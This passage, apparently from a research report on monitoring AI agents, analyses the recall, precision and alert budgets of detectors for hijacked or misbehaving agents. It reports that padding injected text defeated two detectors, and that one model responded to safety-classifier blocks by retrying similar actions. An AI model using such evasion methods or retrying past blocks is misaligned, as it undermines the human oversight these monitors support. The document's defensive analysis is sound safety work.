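Abbasi and colleagues produced such a blind spot by lengthening the attacker's planted text. Their detectors of hijacked agents relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text in each hijacked run reduced recall from 68% to zero for the neural network on tool calls and from 77% to 3% for the logistic regression. The researchers did not test whether the longer attacks would still work on an agent. If the attacks do work, an attacker could repeat them with little risk of being caught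 by either detector.

Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row shows how much a rule based on repeated blocks depends on the classifier's recall. In tests on the 2026 incidents, the classifier would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. If the blocks were independent, three in a row would take about seven actions on average. In Anthropic's limited replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which led to another block. For the internal research model, the classifier would have blocked only 7% of actions. On the same assumption, three blocks in a row would take about 3,100 actions on average, and reaching the limit of 20 in total would take nearly 300, during which the model could do a lot of harm.

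### Precision that detectors have reached

The next table gives precision at a fixed recall of 80%. The last two columns name a detector that has reached roughly that recall at or near the row's false-positive rate. With recall and the false-positive rate fixed, precision depends only on the base rate, so that detector would achieve every precision in its row at the corresponding base rate.

| False-positive rate | Base rate 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | Reached on known behaviour | Reached on unfamiliar behaviour |
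|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.0004% | Logistic regression | GPT-4.1 as judge |
| 5% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.0016% | Auto mode | AlignmentCheck, on one of two benchmarks |
| 1% | 62% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 0.008% | Auto mode | None |
| 0.1% | 94% | 44% | 7.4% | 0.08% | Step-embedding network | None |
| 0.01% | 99% | 89% | 44% | 0.8% | None | None |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 89% | 7.4% | None | None |

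Abbasi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to detect hijacked agents. They also tested a step-embedding network, which converts each step of a run into numbers that represent its meaning. The network had 80% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Auto mode had 83% recall at a 0.4% false-positive rate on real actions by Anthropic's staff and their agents.

That last result is probably too optimistic, because the harmless and hijacked runs in the benchmark differed in their wording. Auto mode's false-positive rate comes from real work, but it is measured per action. If errors were independent, a harmless run with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. Auto mode's false-positive rate per run would therefore be higher than any in the table.

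The word-frequency classifier raised no false alarms, but Abbasi and colleagues tested it on only 825 harmless runs. Its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, so it does not fill the two bottom rows.

The entries for unfamiliar behaviour are based on a looser standard. GPT-4.1's result comes from the tests in which Srivastav and colleagues did not describe the manipulation. AlignmentCheck's result is for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo, and its false-positive rate on AgentDrift was 31%. AlignmentCheck's prompt describes what to look for, so only the data were unfamiliar, not the kind of misbehaviour.

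The step-embedding network shows how much a detector's performance can drop between the two columns. For each of the benchmark's five domains, such as medicine or banking, Abbasi and colleagues trained the network on the other four and tested it on the one left out. In three domains, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In the other two, its recall fell to 35% and 62%.

For a behaviour that occurs in one run in 10,000, the best result on known behaviour gives a precision of 7.4%, well above the 0.5% threshold for human review in the earlier example. The best result on unfamiliar behaviour gives about 0.16%, or more than 600 alerts for each real case. At $10,000 of damage, that precision justifies only automated re-reading. If early detection avoids $90,000, the threshold falls to 0.06% and human review becomes worthwhile. But a million runs would produce about 50,000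 alerts, which would take one reviewer more than six years to read.

### Damage that nobody can price

The cost rule requires a figure for D, and nobody has a credible one for the worst acts. Costs are hard to estimate even for wars. The World Bank put Syria's lost output from 2011 to 2016 at $226 billion, which Mueller and Rauh describe as only a small share of the total cost. They also write that good estimates of what prevention costs and how often it works are hard to find. No comparable record exists for a catastrophe caused by an AI system.

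The threshold is inversely proportional to the damage, D, so a thousandfold uncertainty about D makes the threshold equally uncertain. If a review costs $25 and works half the time, the threshold is one in 20 million for damage of $1 billion and one in 20 billion for damage of $1 trillion. Either threshold would probably justify a human review of nearly every run, which no team could carry out.

With a fixed alert budget, the team decides how many alerts reviewers can read carefully each week and gives them the most suspicious ones. If every real case would do the same damage and a review is equally likely to prevent it, this order prevents the most damage, however large the damage per case is. If some acts would clearly be worse than others, the team can give each severity level its own budget without estimating how much damage each level would do.

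The budget still implies a dollar value for the damage. If reviewers stop at an alert with a 0.5% probability of being real misbehaviour, the team is acting as if the damage were about $10,000. If the team believes the damage could reach $1 billion, it has too few reviewers or too weak a detector. This seems a better basis for arguing about staffing than a guess at the cost of a catastrophe.

A rule handles some acts better than a budget does. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the context strongly suggests that the user wants it. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such a rule doesn't require an estimate of probability or damage, but someone has to describe the act in advance, so the rule offers little protection against unfamiliar acts.

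A detector can also raise roughly the usual number of alerts while missing most attacks, so reviewers can't tell from a steady alert count that it still works. When Abbasi and colleagues tested on a domain left out of training, the logistic regression flagged 50% to 72% of harmless runs. They then reset the thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain, so that each detector flagged the same share of runs as before. The logistic regression's false-positive rate fell to between 22% and 31%, but the recall of the neural network on tool calls fell to between 12% and 27%.

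Ranking alerts by probability alone also favours recurrences. In the earlier example of 10,000 deployment-weeks, 91% of alerts soon after an episode were real, compared with 3% after a long clean period. The first group would fill a budget of 150 alerts a week and leave no room for onsets. If the team reserved 50 places for deployments with a clean record, reviewers would see one or two real onsets a week. They would give up about 45 correct alerts about recurrences, but the team could find most of those recurrences anyway by following up known episodes.
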